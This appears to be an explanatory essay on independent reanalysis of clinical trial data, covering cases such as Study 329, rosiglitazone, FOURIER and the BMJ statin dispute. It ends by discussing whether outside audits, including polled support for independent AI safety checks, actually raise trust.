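The FDA never approved paroxetine for depression in children or adolescents, but doctors could still prescribe it. According to New York's attorney general, they wrote more than two million prescriptions for young people in 2002, after a marketing campaign that claimed "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety" for the drug in Study 329. In 2004 the FDA required antidepressants of this class to carry its strongest warning, about suicidal thoughts and behaviour. By the time the reanalysis appeared, doctors had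 known of the risk for more than a decade, so *Will Paroxetine Controversy Change Clinical Practice?* in Psychiatric News predicted little change in prescribing.

In July 2012 GSK pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $3 billion to settle US criminal and civil charges over several drugs. The government alleged, among other things, that the company had "participated in preparing, publishing and distributing a misleading medical journal article", meaning the 2001 paper. The authors were not parties to the settlement, and the *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry*, which had published the paper, left it unchanged.

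The journal's editor, Andres Martin, had already reviewed the matter and concluded in 2010 that no action was necessary. He said he had consulted the authors, clinical experts and lawyers, among others, but the minutes of the meeting where he described the review contain no specific findings. Brown University, where lead author Martin Keller worked, answered a call for retraction in 2011 by saying it took such questions seriously but could not discuss individual cases. When the reanalysis came out, nine of the original authors told Retraction Watch that calling their trial misreported was "pejorative and wrong".

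The first formal warning on the paper followed a lawsuit. On 8 September 2025 George Murgatroyd, a lawyer who had represented families of children who killed themselves after taking Paxil, sued the academy that owns the journal and its publisher, Elsevier. He argued that they were misleading consumers in Washington, D.C., by selling the article. On 30 September the journal attached an expression of concern and announced a further review, as reported in Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil "Study 329" earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). The journal did not explain in the notice what the concerns were. Murgatroyd and Jureidini both credit the lawsuit for the notice, but the academy declined to discuss the timing.

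A judge dismissed the case on 24 March 2026, ruling that Murgatroyd lacked standing because he had not plausibly shown that a journal article was a consumer good or service under the law he relied on (Retraction Watch, *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil 'Study 329'*, 2026). Murgatroyd may refile with a different legal argument. Days before the ruling, he had asked the US National Library of Medicine to reconsider whether to keep indexing the journal. His letter, *Formal Request for MEDLINE/PubMed Reevaluation* (Murgatroyd, 2026), lists five formal requests for retraction made between 2009 and 2023. He was still waiting for the result of the journal's review when the case ended, and the journalist Maryanne Demasi wrote in *Study 329 lawsuit collapses* that the journal had "gone silent".

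## How often reanalysis changes the conclusion, and how it can mislead

Outsiders reanalysed Study 329 because they suspected that its published account was wrong. Cases like this cannot show how often an ordinary trial would fail the same check. Some researchers have estimated that rate from published reanalyses, while others have chosen a set of trials first and then asked for the data. The two groups have reached very different figures.

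### The 2014 survey

Ebrahim, Sohani and colleagues (2014), in *Reanalyses of randomized clinical trial data*, searched the medical database MEDLINE for studies that retested a published trial's hypothesis using its individual patient data. They found 37 reanalyses in 36 articles. Thirteen of the 37 (35%) reached a different conclusion about which patients doctors should treat, or how many.

This figure is weak evidence that outsiders catch sponsors exaggerating, although people often cite it that way. Wholly independent authors carried out only five of the 37 reanalyses. Of the 13 that changed a conclusion, nine found that doctors should treat more patients, three that they should treat different patients, and one that they should treat fewer. If sceptics had been exposing inflated claims, most of the changes would have been towards treating fewer patients. One of the 13, according to HCPLive,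 concerned a 2001 trial that had found methotrexate ineffective for scleroderma, a disease that hardens the skin. The reanalysis used a different statistical approach and was more favourable to the drug, and the leader of the original trial was one of its authors.

The numbers often changed little. Four reanalyses reversed the direction of the effect, two altered its size and four altered its statistical significance, so at least three of the 13 reanalyses that changed a conclusion did so for some other reason. The Hospitalist describes a case in which the investigators had applied an updated haemoglobin threshold for starting therapy.

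Stanford University's announcement of the survey overstated the result. In *Re-analysis of clinical trial data can change conclusions, say researchers*, Conger (2014) wrote that as many as a third of published trials could be reanalysed in ways that modify their conclusions. The survey had found changed conclusions in a third of published reanalyses, which cover a tiny and unusual selection of trials. John Ioannidis, who co-wrote the survey, said that the high share "may be partly an artifact", because a reanalysis that confirms the original is hard to publish.

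This effect could be large. Suppose researchers reanalyse 100 trials and the conclusion changes in ten. If journals publish all ten but only 18 of the 90 confirmations, 36% of the 28 published reanalyses will report a changed conclusion. The survey may also have missed some reanalyses. In a letter about the survey, Platts-Mills and Jones recommended a search that did not depend on how MEDLINE classifies articles.

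### Trials chosen in advance

Picking the trials before seeing any data avoids most of this problem. *Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals* (Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues, 2018) covered 37 trials from the *BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine*, which require authors to share their data. *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* (Siebert, Gaba and colleagues, 2022) covered 62 studies, drawn at random from the 292 main studies behind new medicines that the EU approved after favourable opinions in 2017 to 2019. Naudet's *Inferential reproducibility of therapeutic research* describes a third project, which sampled 62 trials from three data-sharing platforms. After delays over contracts and peer review, the project stopped in 2024 with a third of the trials reanalysed.

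| Study | Trials chosen | Trials reanalysed or with usable data | Conclusion reproduced | Discrepancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naudet and colleagues, two journals | 37 | 17 | 16 (14 of them in full) | Two small errors; one article too vague to check |
| Siebert and colleagues, European approvals | 62 | 10 | 10 | Five needed a second attempt |
| Naudet, platforms (unfinished) | 62 | 21 | 18 | Three awaiting a second check |

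None of these 48 trials has so far turned out to have a wrong main conclusion, although four remain unresolved. Naudet and colleagues found only minor errors. In a trial of brief therapy for people who had attempted suicide, the original code treated repeated attempts by one patient as separate observations. Correcting this left the estimated risk reduction at 83% and barely changed the confidence interval. In a back pain trial, the reanalysts got slightly different effect sizes and counted one more patient in one analysis.

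In a harder test by Siebert and colleagues, one researcher assembled the data and the protocol. Another, who agreed not to look at the company's reports, code or statistical analysis plan, wrote his own plan and ran the analysis. Two colleagues then compared his conclusions with the published ones. If they differed, he could read the company's plan and correct his analysis where the plans diverged. He needed this step for at least one result in five of the ten trials. A protocol evidently leaves enough open that a competent analyst can reach a different conclusion from the sponsor's without either side having done anything improper.

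Some of the discrepancies came from the reanalysis itself. In a trial of the antidepressant esketamine, the analyst had no clear list of the randomised patients and included six people who had never been randomised. In a multiple sclerosis trial, he counted one patient twice because the person had been screened twice and this wasn't visible in the anonymised file. Another company had deleted patients' body weights to protect their privacy, so nobody could recheck the result for weight.

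An article can also mislead even when its numbers are reproduced. In another esketamine trial the higher dose failed, so under the protocol the researchers should not have tested the lower one. The article reported a p-value of 0.027 for the lower dose anyway and described the trial as supportive evidence. Siebert and colleagues counted the trial as reproduced but judged that the article contained spin.

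Access was the greater obstacle. The European data took a median of 253 days to arrive, compared with four days for data from the two journals. The companies behind 40 of the 52 missing trials had a data-sharing policy. According to an abstract for the Peer Review Congress, the sponsors of 48 of the 52 replied. The most common reason for refusal was that a trial's extension was still running. Pfizer turned down one request for lack of scientific merit, although a journal had already peer-reviewed the project's protocol. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* (Bergeat, Lombard and colleagues, 2022) compared 65 trials from before the medical editors' data-sharing policy with 65 from after it and found no association between the policy and actual sharing.

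Siebert and colleagues report that only 16% of the European trials were reproducible, because they count every trial without data as a failure. That figure is a fair measure of transparency but not of accuracy. All ten trials that were reanalysed matched their published results, but this is weak evidence of accuracy too. If a quarter of all such trials had a wrong main result, ten chosen at random would still all pass about 6% of the time, and these ten were not chosen at random, since their sponsors had agreed to share data.

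### Why the figures differ

The later samples tested whether an independent analyst who follows the stated method gets the stated result. Most of the reanalyses in the 2014 survey instead changed the method or the definition of the outcome, often to answer a question that the first analysis could not. A trial's figures can be reproduced exactly even when a different definition of the outcome would lead to a different conclusion.

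Selection also widened the gap between the two figures. People tend to reanalyse a trial when they expect a different answer, and they struggle to publish if they don't find one. In the samples, investigators who expected an embarrassing answer could decline to share their data. Naudet and colleagues acknowledge that investigators who are confident of their results may share more readily. The trials they reanalysed were also unusual, because 26 of the 37 had no private sponsor and only one was fully funded by a company.

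The most important limit is that the reanalysts started from cleaned files, almost always ready to analyse, after staff had copied, coded and judged the events. They looked only at primary outcomes, which left out most of the data on harms. The avacopan trial would have passed such a test, since the FDA reran the company's submitted data and got the company's figures. The samples suggest that published main results usually match the final dataset, but they do not measure how often a conclusion would change if outsiders went back to the case report forms of randomly chosen company trials.

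### Rosiglitazone

One large reanalysis of RECORD, GSK's trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone (Avandia), went back to the trial's records and largely confirmed what the company had published. RECORD had compared the drug with older treatments in 4,447 patients. Suspicion of the drug had grown after a 2007 meta-analysis, a study that pools many trials, estimated that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher on rosiglitazone. Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009), in *Rosiglitazone*, reanalysed those trials by several methods and warned that, with so few heart attacks and deaths, the result can vary substantially with the method.

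RECORD had found no overall increase in deaths or heart problems, but doctors and patients knew which drug each patient was taking, and the FDA's advisers worried that staff had missed or mishandled events. The agency required GSK to commission a fresh review. The Duke Clinical Research Institute, which later re-judged the avacopan trial, carried it out. Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues (2013) explain in *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* that the original committee had examined only deaths and hospital stays. Duke's staff searched the whole database by computer, read the case report forms for anything the program had missed, and asked hospitals for more documents. They removed information about the assigned drug before doctors judged 314 deaths, 1,474 suspected heart attacks and 422 suspected strokes.

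The table gives the number of patients who had each event on rosiglitazone and on the older drugs. A hazard ratio compares how quickly events occur in two groups, and a value above 1 means more harm on rosiglitazone.

| Outcome | Original count | Original hazard ratio (95% interval) | Duke's count | Duke's hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 64 and 56 | 1.14 (0.80–1.63) | 68 and 60 | 1.13 (0.80–1.59) |
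| Stroke | 46 and 63 | 0.72 (0.49–1.06) | 50 and 63 | 0.79 (0.54–1.14) |
| Death from any cause | 136 and 157 | 0.86 (0.68–1.08) | 139 and 160 | 0.86 (0.68–1.08) |
| Any of: heart attack, stroke, death from cardiovascular or unknown cause | 154 and 165 | 0.93 (0.74–1.15) | 181 and 188 | 0.95 (0.78–1.17) |

Duke found events that the first team had missed, including 20 unreported deaths, eight of them before the cut-off date. But the missing events were spread across both groups, so the comparison between them hardly changed. In November 2013 the FDA lifted some of its restrictions on prescribing. The agency said the data did not confirm the 2007 warning, according to the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013).

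The data did not refute the warning either, because the interval for heart attacks still allows an increase of up to 59%, a range that includes the 2007 estimate. Duke's doctors thought they had enough information to judge only 45.5% of the deaths by current standards. GSK paid for the work, and leaders of the original trial helped write the article. But the FDA had reviewed the protocol before the work began, which left the company less room to influence the result.

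### The bone-growth protein

Medtronic sells rhBMP-2 (Infuse), an engineered protein that surgeons use to make vertebrae grow together. In 2011 a group of surgeons argued in *The Spine Journal* that the company-sponsored trials had seriously under-reported its harms. Medtronic responded by giving Yale University its trial data and $2.5 million. Yale's YODA Project chose teams at the University of York and Oregon Health & Science University to review the data independently of each other. Both teams published their reviews in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in June 2013.

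The teams agreed that the protein gave patients little or no benefit beyond that of an ordinary bone graft. York found that vertebrae fused somewhat more often with the protein but that the reduction in pain was too small to matter clinically. Oregon concluded that the protein had no proven clinical advantage. York estimated that the risk of cancer was about twice as high with the protein (interval 0.86 to 4.54) and called the evidence inconclusive. Oregon estimated that the risk at two years was 3.45 times as high (interval 1.98 to 6.00) but stressed that there were few cases.

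Both teams had the same company data, so the gap must come largely from their decisions about which studies to pool and how to count cases. A reader who saw only Oregon's figure would have thought the cancer risk statistically established, though York's figure left it uncertain. Doctors who had both reviews could see that both teams found a weak clinical benefit, but that the estimated size of the cancer risk depended on who did the analysis.

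### Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine

In October 2026 four researchers published a check of Pfizer's vaccine trial. One of them, the statistician Kaiser Fung, describes it in *Replicating science* (2026). A freedom-of-information request had produced many thousands of poorly organised documents, including the datasets and programs behind the article on the vaccine's six-month results. The team picked several of the main tables on effectiveness and safety, worked through Pfizer's code and reproduced almost all the numbers.

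The result is more persuasive because a co-author, Peter Doshi, had publicly questioned the trial years earlier and so had good reason to report any mismatch he found. In *Pfizer and Moderna’s “95% effective” vaccines*, Doshi (2021) argued that side effects such as a sore arm or fever could have let participants and doctors work out who had received the vaccine. He worried that this could bias the count of Covid-19 cases, because diagnosis involved some judgement.

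But rerunning the company's code cannot answer Doshi's original objection, because if participants guessed their treatment and reported symptoms differently, the bias is already in the dataset. The team also could not find the code for the article's best-known chart, which shows cases building up day by day in the two groups. When it tried to calculate protection against hospital admission, it found 43 cases marked as Covid-19 hospitalisations but only 31 marked as severe. Some people with milder illness may have gone into hospital, but Fung says an analyst cannot explain such findings without knowing how staff collected each item.

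### Hindsight and analysts' choices

Reanalysts usually know the published result before they start, so repeated testing is as much a risk with critics as with sponsors. A critic who dislikes the result can keep changing the method until the answer changes. The original investigators of a failed trial face the same temptation when they reanalyse it years later with a more favourable method.

Even analysts with no motive to reach a particular answer can get different results from the same data. In *Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data*, Burgwinkel, Chiam and colleagues (2026) gave five teams of doctoral students the data from a German trial of an added chemotherapy drug for rectal cancer, along with the published article and help from the original investigators. Most teams reproduced the main finding on how long patients survived without the cancer returning, and all reached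 the same conclusion in the main statistical test. But one team used the wrong variables to recalculate the planned number of patients, another mishandled the last year of follow-up, and a third got different results in some subgroups.

Some mismatches came from the original material. No team could reproduce the figures for local recurrence, because the original analysts had added 19 records that were not in the shared file. The students could reproduce the published results by age group only after moving the boundary between two groups by one year. Without the original investigators' help, a suspicious outsider might have taken the missing records for manipulation.

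Results can vary much more when the question leaves analysts more choices. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant link and nine did not. Estimates of darker-skinned players' odds of getting a red card ranged from 11% lower than those of lighter-skinned players to almost three times as high. The cancer trial had randomised patients and a primary endpoint fixed in advance, which left its analysts far fewer decisions. A reanalysis of a trial's planned main result therefore deserves more confidence than one of a side effect or a subgroup that nobody had planned to study.

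### The FOURIER deaths

Missing records caused a sharper dispute over FOURIER, Amgen's trial of the cholesterol drug evolocumab (Repatha) in 27,564 patients. The 2017 article reported fewer heart attacks and strokes on the drug but no reduction in deaths, with 444 on evolocumab and 426 on placebo. Erviti, Wright and colleagues (2022), in *Restoring mortality data in the FOURIER cardiovascular outcomes trial*, re-examined the deaths using the clinical study report. For 360 of the 870 deaths (41%), the trial's adjudication committee had settled on a different cause from the one the local doctor gave.

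When the reanalysts reclassified the deaths, they counted 113 from heart causes among patients on evolocumab and 88 among those on placebo. The p-value was 0.08, so the difference could be chance, but they warned of possible harm to the heart and told doctors to be sceptical about prescribing the drug. The TIMI Study Group, the Boston academics who had led the trial, rejected the analysis because the committee had judged the deaths without knowing which treatment patients had received, and had used fuller medical records than the summaries in the study report.

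The academics have the better argument on method. An adjudication committee exists to overrule a local doctor when the evidence supports a different conclusion, so frequent disagreement between them is not by itself a sign of error. The Study 329 reanalysts worked more closely from the original records than the company's coders had, but the FOURIER reanalysts had less complete records than the committee. That also meant outsiders could not confirm that the committee had used its records well.

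Reclassification also cannot change how many people died. The trial had 18 more deaths on evolocumab among about 27,500 patients, a difference that chance could easily produce. In a later extension, 6,635 of these patients were all given evolocumab, and those who had started it earlier had fewer cardiovascular deaths. This is reassuring but not decisive, because the extension included only patients who had survived and agreed to continue. The reanalysis gave a reason to release the adjudication files, but it was too weak to support advice on prescribing.

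### Six Cities and the demand for raw data

A company can also demand a reanalysis to discredit research that threatens it. In 1993 Harvard researchers reported on 8,111 adults in six American cities whom they had followed for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other risks, they found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied on this study and a larger one from the American Cancer Society when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997.

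The limits would cost industry a great deal. Companies, trade groups and sympathetic members of Congress demanded the raw data. The Harvard team had promised its participants confidentiality and would not give their records to opponents of the rule. Instead, it asked the Health Effects Institute to arrange an independent reanalysis. The EPA and vehicle manufacturers both fund the institute, so neither side could easily dismiss it as the other's agent.

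The institute chose a team under Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team checked samples of the questionnaires and death certificates against the computer files, reran the original analysis and tried many alternative models. In 2000 it reported that the death rate in the most polluted city was 28% higher, compared with the Harvard team's figure of 26%. It also found the link was stronger among people with less education. The original study was not a randomised trial, so confirming its figures could not prove that particles caused the deaths, but the alternative models showed the link did not depend on one convenient choice of method.

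The campaign continued after the confirmation. Congress had already passed the Shelby Amendment in 1998, which lets people use freedom-of-information law to request data from federally funded research, but not from studies that companies paid for themselves. In 2018 the EPA proposed giving less weight to studies whose underlying data were not available for checking, which would have affected much research that relies on private medical records. The agency issued the final rule in January 2021, and a federal court struck it down weeks later.

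Sincere and hostile requests for data both appeal to transparency, so nobody can tell them apart by reading them. Science Codex's *Reanalyses of data from randomized clinical trials can lead to different conclusions* lists "rogue" reanalysis by people with conflicts of interest among the standard objections to open data. The objection is reasonable, but refusing data on that basis would also have excluded the critics who reanalysed Study 329. The Six Cities case suggests that it is better to let an intermediary that both sides accept choose the analysts and control the records than to refuse access.

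### Safeguards for reanalysts

Reanalysts can best protect against hindsight by registering a plan before they open the data. Siebert and colleagues also had a journal review and accept their protocol before they began, so they could expect to publish whatever they found. Acceptance in advance removes the bias against publishing confirmations, which may have distorted the 2014 survey. Their analyst was still not fully blind to the results, because he knew that the trials had led to approvals and were therefore mostly positive. When a result is already well known, a registered plan mainly lets readers see which analyses were added later.

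Neutral funding matters most when the work calls for judgement. Medtronic paid for both bone-protein reviews, but Yale chose the reviewers, and neither team reached conclusions favourable to the product. Sponsor funding does less harm when someone else selects the analysts and the sponsor cannot stop publication. Analysts with a prior stake can still take part, since they are often the only people willing to do the work, but a neutral colleague should make any judgements about individual patients.

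Sharing the code lets others find the exact step where two analyses diverge. Fung's team posted an annotated version of Pfizer's programs, and the five student teams posted their scripts. But the link in the German trial's article that should have led to the protocol and code no longer worked. No student team could reproduce that trial's exact p-value, because the analysis used random numbers and the investigators had not recorded the number that starts the random sequence.

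A second team can catch mistakes that the first missed. Burgwinkel and colleagues cite a 2018 trial of a programme to help people manage chronic lung disease. The investigators reported a benefit, but later found that a coding error had swapped the two groups and that the programme had apparently done harm. Two statisticians independently reanalysed the data and found another, smaller error before *JAMA* published a corrected version. If two teams start from the same cleaned file, their analyses will share any mistakes already in it, so at least one team should check a sample of the original records, as Krewski's group did.

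The student teams together spent several hundred hours on one trial, though experienced analysts would need fewer. AI may reduce the routine part of the work. Burgwinkel and colleagues describe a tool called Reproducibility Copilot that cut the time needed to redo a paper's calculations from more than 30 hours to about one.

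## What exposure and independent checking do to public trust

Supporters of independent checks often argue that they will increase public trust, but the philosopher Onora O'Neill treats this as the wrong aim in her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*. People decide whether to trust a person or company, but its trustworthiness depends on its own honesty, competence and reliability. Investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions, while some parents refused the MMR vaccine because they wrongly thought it riskier than measles. In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill said she would aim for "more trust in the trustworthy, but not in the untrustworthy". By that standard, a reanalysis that stops doctors believing in an ineffective drug has succeeded even though trust has fallen.

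O'Neill argues that audits and similar systems are meant to give institutions a reason to behave well and to give outsiders evidence for deciding whom to trust. A system can do the first and fail at the second. Her medical example is the consent form, which may protect a doctor from legal liability but is too hard for many patients to understand.

She also doubts that opinion polls are very useful. In a 2007 British poll, 90% of people said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, but that does not help a patient decide whether to believe a particular doctor. A more useful study would test whether people believe sound claims more readily than unsound ones. Such a test is difficult with real products, because researchers seldom know for certain which claims are sound.

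### How doctors respond to a company's name

*A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) avoided this problem by using invented trials. The researchers sent abstracts to 503 American specialists in internal medicine, and 269 took part. Each doctor read three abstracts, on made-up drugs for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina, as The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* explains. The researchers varied the rigour of the trial (high, medium or low) and the funding statement, which named a large drug company, named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US public funder of medical research, or was left out.

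The doctors recognised rigorous trials, had more confidence in them and were more willing to prescribe the drugs tested. But when a trial named a company as its funder, they rated its methods lower, believed its result less and were less willing to act on it. They had the most confidence in NIH-funded trials, according to NEJM Clinician. Aaron Kesselheim said in a press release carried by Medical Xpress (2012) that doctors marked down company-funded research "similarly for high-quality studies and low-quality studies".

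An abstract can show that a trial used sound methods, but not whether the sponsor switched the endpoint or left another trial unpublished. If company trials have more of these hidden problems, doctors are right to discount them, however rigorous the design looks. The Incidental Economist makes a similar defence but adds that nobody knows how large the discount should be. Nejstgaard and colleagues found modest exaggeration in trials that funders had probably influenced, which justifies some doubt but not general disbelief. The drawback is that a company cannot escape the discount by running a better trial, although a better trial still earns more confidence overall.

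Two other randomised experiments found no clear effect. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, general practitioners read abstracts of real trials. Some versions named the funder, some also gave the authors' financial ties, and some gave neither. The doctors' confidence in the conclusions did not differ significantly between versions. They rated the treatment's benefit 0.8 points lower when an abstract disclosed both than when it disclosed neither. The uncertainty interval ran from 1.7 points lower to 0.02 points higher, so disclosure may still have reduced their ratings.

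*The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* tested how credible Dutch psychiatrists found trial abstracts. Abstracts that disclosed industry funding had an average credibility score of 4.64 across 206 ratings, and those that did not averaged 4.76 across 187 ratings. The trial's result made a larger difference, with abstracts reporting negative results scoring 0.81 points higher than those reporting positive ones (interval 0.43 to 1.18). These psychiatrists seem to have distrusted positive results regardless of who funded the trial.

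The findings may differ because each doctor in Kesselheim's experiment saw several funding statements side by side, which would have drawn attention to them. All three experiments measured doctors' reactions to abstracts, not their prescribing, and members of the public may respond differently. The Incidental Economist mentions studies in which patients trusted their doctors more after the doctors disclosed financial ties. Such disclosure can reassure people without giving them evidence that the advice is sound.

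### The statin dispute

A reanalysis can also mislead the public. In October 2013 the *BMJ* published an article on statins, which lower cholesterol and help prevent heart attacks and strokes. John Abramson and colleagues had reanalysed results from the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration, a group that pools patient data from large statin trials. They argued that statins did not reduce overall deaths among people at low risk, and wrote that side effects occurred in 18 to 20% of people. A second *BMJ* article that week, by Aseem Malhotra, repeated the figure.

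Abramson's team took the figure from an observational study, not from the reanalysis. The study had counted events that patients or doctors might blame on statins, but it had no comparison group, so nobody could tell how many of those patients would have had the same symptoms anyway. In *Adverse effects of statins* (2014), the *BMJ*'s editor, Fiona Godlee, explained how the mistake got through. The first draft misread the study as showing that 18% of patients had stopped taking statins because of such events, and neither the reviewers nor the editors noticed. During revision the team stated the figure with more certainty and rounded it up to "nearly 20%" in a summary box. The journal did not send the revised version to outside reviewers.

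The correction took seven months. A reader questioned the figure on the journal's website almost immediately. Rory Collins, the Oxford professor who headed the trialists' group, complained to Godlee but declined to write a response for publication, and in March 2014 he went to the press. The *BMJ* and the authors withdrew the figure on 15 May. Collins wanted the journal to retract both articles because he feared that high-risk patients would stop treatment and die.

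Godlee passed that decision to a panel. Heath, Evans and colleagues wrote in *Report of the independent panel considering the retraction of two articles* that two statisticians independently checked every number in Abramson's article and found none clearly wrong except the one already withdrawn. The panel decided against retraction (Hawkes, 2014). All its members had some connection with the *BMJ*, so the panel was not fully independent, but it published the statisticians' reports so that readers could check the work. Heath and colleagues also noted that the trialists had not opened their patient-level data to people who questioned their conclusions. Outsiders therefore could not use the trial records to determine how often side effects occurred.

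Later evidence supports Collins on side effects. *Assessment of adverse effects attributed to statin therapy in product labels* (Reith, Blackwell and colleagues, 2026) used individual patient data from 19 blinded trials with 123,940 participants. Muscle problems and diabetes were already known effects of statins. Of 66 other side effects listed on product labels, only four were significantly more common on statins than on placebo. Abnormal liver tests, for example, affected an extra 0.13% of patients a year. Earlier work had estimated that milder muscle symptoms affected about an extra 1% of patients, mostly in the first year.

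The analysis comes from Collins's own collaboration, so it is not an outside check. Trials can also miss problems that ordinary patients have, because some exclude people who have several illnesses or who react badly to the drug before randomisation. But the trials would have to miss a great many cases for the true figure to approach 18%.

### Did the coverage stop people taking statins?

Matthews, Herrett and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of statin related media coverage on use of statins*, examined prescriptions from January 2011 to March 2015 in a database covering about 7% of the UK population. They compared the months before October 2013 with those after March 2014, allowing for seasonal patterns and existing trends. After the media coverage, the odds that a current user would stop taking statins were 11% higher among people with no history of heart disease or stroke, and 12% higher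 among people with such a history. Eligible patients were no less likely to start taking them. However, doctors recorded fewer heart risk scores, so fewer people may have discussed taking a statin.

The researchers estimated that about 219,000 extra people across the UK stopped taking statins in the six months after the coverage. They assumed that these people had an average 20% risk of a heart attack, stroke or similar event over ten years, and that statins would have cut this risk by 19%. They projected at least 2,173 extra events over the decade if two-thirds of these people soon restarted, and 6,372 if none did. The study did not count actual heart attacks.

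A study of this type cannot prove that the coverage caused people to stop taking statins. In two checks, Matthews and colleagues found no change in prescriptions for glaucoma drugs, which people also take for years as a precaution, and no effect when they reran the analysis as if the coverage had come a year earlier. But something else that affected only statins could have happened in the same months. For example, British officials were then proposing to offer statins to many more people, which might have made some existing users reconsider. The database also cannot show whether patients or their doctors made the decision.

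The study also cannot isolate the effect of the false figure. Coverage peaked in March 2014, the month Collins went to the press, so people who stopped taking statins may have heard attacks on the drugs, on the *BMJ*, or both. Still, the timing is consistent with such an effect, and an Australian study cited by Matthews and colleagues found a 29% rise in people stopping statins in the week of a television programme critical of them.

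The rise in stopping affected patients with existing heart disease as much as everyone else, which is worrying because Abramson's article was about people at low risk. Reith and colleagues estimate that five years on an effective statin would prevent a major event in about 10% of patients with existing disease, compared with 5% of those at increased risk who have not yet had one. The rise lasted about six months, a pattern the researchers looked for only after seeing the data. Its end does not mean that those who had stopped started again.

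The episode is a reason to check a reanalysis carefully before publication and to correct errors quickly. It is a weaker reason to keep such disputes from patients, because a low-risk patient who stopped treatment after reading accurate figures might have made a reasonable choice.

### What polls measure

Americans have a low opinion of the drug industry and little confidence in AI companies, but pollsters have asked about the two in different ways. Gallup's *Farming, Computer, Restaurant Industries Lead U.S. Ratings* reports yearly ratings of 25 business sectors on a scale from "very positive" to "very negative". In August 2025 the drug industry's rating rose eight points, and the federal government replaced it in last place. Health Populi's *The Least Positively Viewed Industries in America* (2025) reports that more than half of adults still viewed the industry negatively. Gallup asked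 about the industry as a whole, so the answers may reflect prices as much as doubts about safety. The poll also took place before the FDA moved against avacopan.

In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 59% of the US public and 55% of the AI experts who took part had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly (cited in Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026, *Closing the AI Trust Gap*). Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI had cooled after improving for two years, especially among young adults.

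Support for outside checks is much higher, but some of the organisations that measure it also take part in the policy debate. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a survey that Gallup carried out with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technology and national security. Verasight, a polling company, paid for its own survey, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll. The AI Policy Institute, which published *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), is active in the debate over AI rules.

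Fathom campaigns for independent verification organisations, which a government approves to assess AI systems against set criteria. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of Fathom's 2025 poll.

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup (Vigers and Lall) | Who should test AI systems for safety before release (more than one answer possible) | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
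| Verasight, June 2026 | Whether to require independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment | 89% support |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Whether to require "independent safety standards" for AI companies, even if this slows development | 86% support |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Required safety and security measures, or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% to 21% for required measures |
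| Fathom, 2025 | Impression of independent verification organisations | 67% positive |

Verasight also asked about "requiring AI companies to publicly disclose the results of safety testing", and 89% were in favour. The published answers to that question include no "don't know". Verasight let people say they knew too little when it asked about a dispute between the US government and the developer Anthropic: "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. Support for checks is therefore broad, but many supporters have probably given the subject little thought.

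Quinnipiac's result is more informative than most because the question mentioned a cost. Fathom's respondents had probably never heard of an independent verification organisation before the survey described one. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, people who were unsure may have chosen required safety measures because they look moderate beside a ban. But pollsters with different interests all found majority support, so campaigners' choice of wording cannot explain the whole result. None of these polls shows that people would trust an AI product more after an outsider had checked it.

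### Would outside checks raise trust in AI?

There is little direct evidence on this. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reports interviews about labels that would summarise an AI system's performance. Most comments on whether people would trust such labels were positive, and the interviewees most liked the idea of a label from an unbiased outside body. Some worried that technical measurements would overwhelm or bore ordinary users. The interviews collected predictions about how people would react and did not measure actual reactions. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) states that "successful audit completion enhances investor confidence and stakeholder trust" but does not test the claim.

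A convincing experiment could copy Kesselheim's design by varying both how safe an AI product was and who had checked it, then measuring whether an outside check helped people tell safe products from unsafe ones. If the check raised trust in both equally, people would be more confident but no better informed about safety.

The argument that checking builds trust comes partly from economics. Papakonstantinou and colleagues, who propose a certification scheme, argue that buyers discount every AI developer's claims because they cannot tell careful developers from those that only claim to be careful. They argue that an independent certificate would let buyers identify the careful ones. The doctors in Kesselheim's experiment behaved somewhat like these buyers when they discounted both strong and weak company trials. But the experiment did not test whether an outside check would have removed the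 discount.

Others expect checks mainly to expose faults and lower trust, at least at first. O'Neill observes that accountability grew stricter over 20 or 30 years while polls generally reported declining trust. This doesn't show that one caused the other. Declining trust may have prompted the stricter rules, and she accepts that some institutions had behaved badly. She is more persuasive when she points out that the news covers misconduct but rarely good conduct. The public may therefore hear mainly about the products that fail a check, even if most pass. Similarly, Papakonstantinou and colleagues concede that developers who document their systems' weaknesses give critics and lawyers material that secretive rivals do not.

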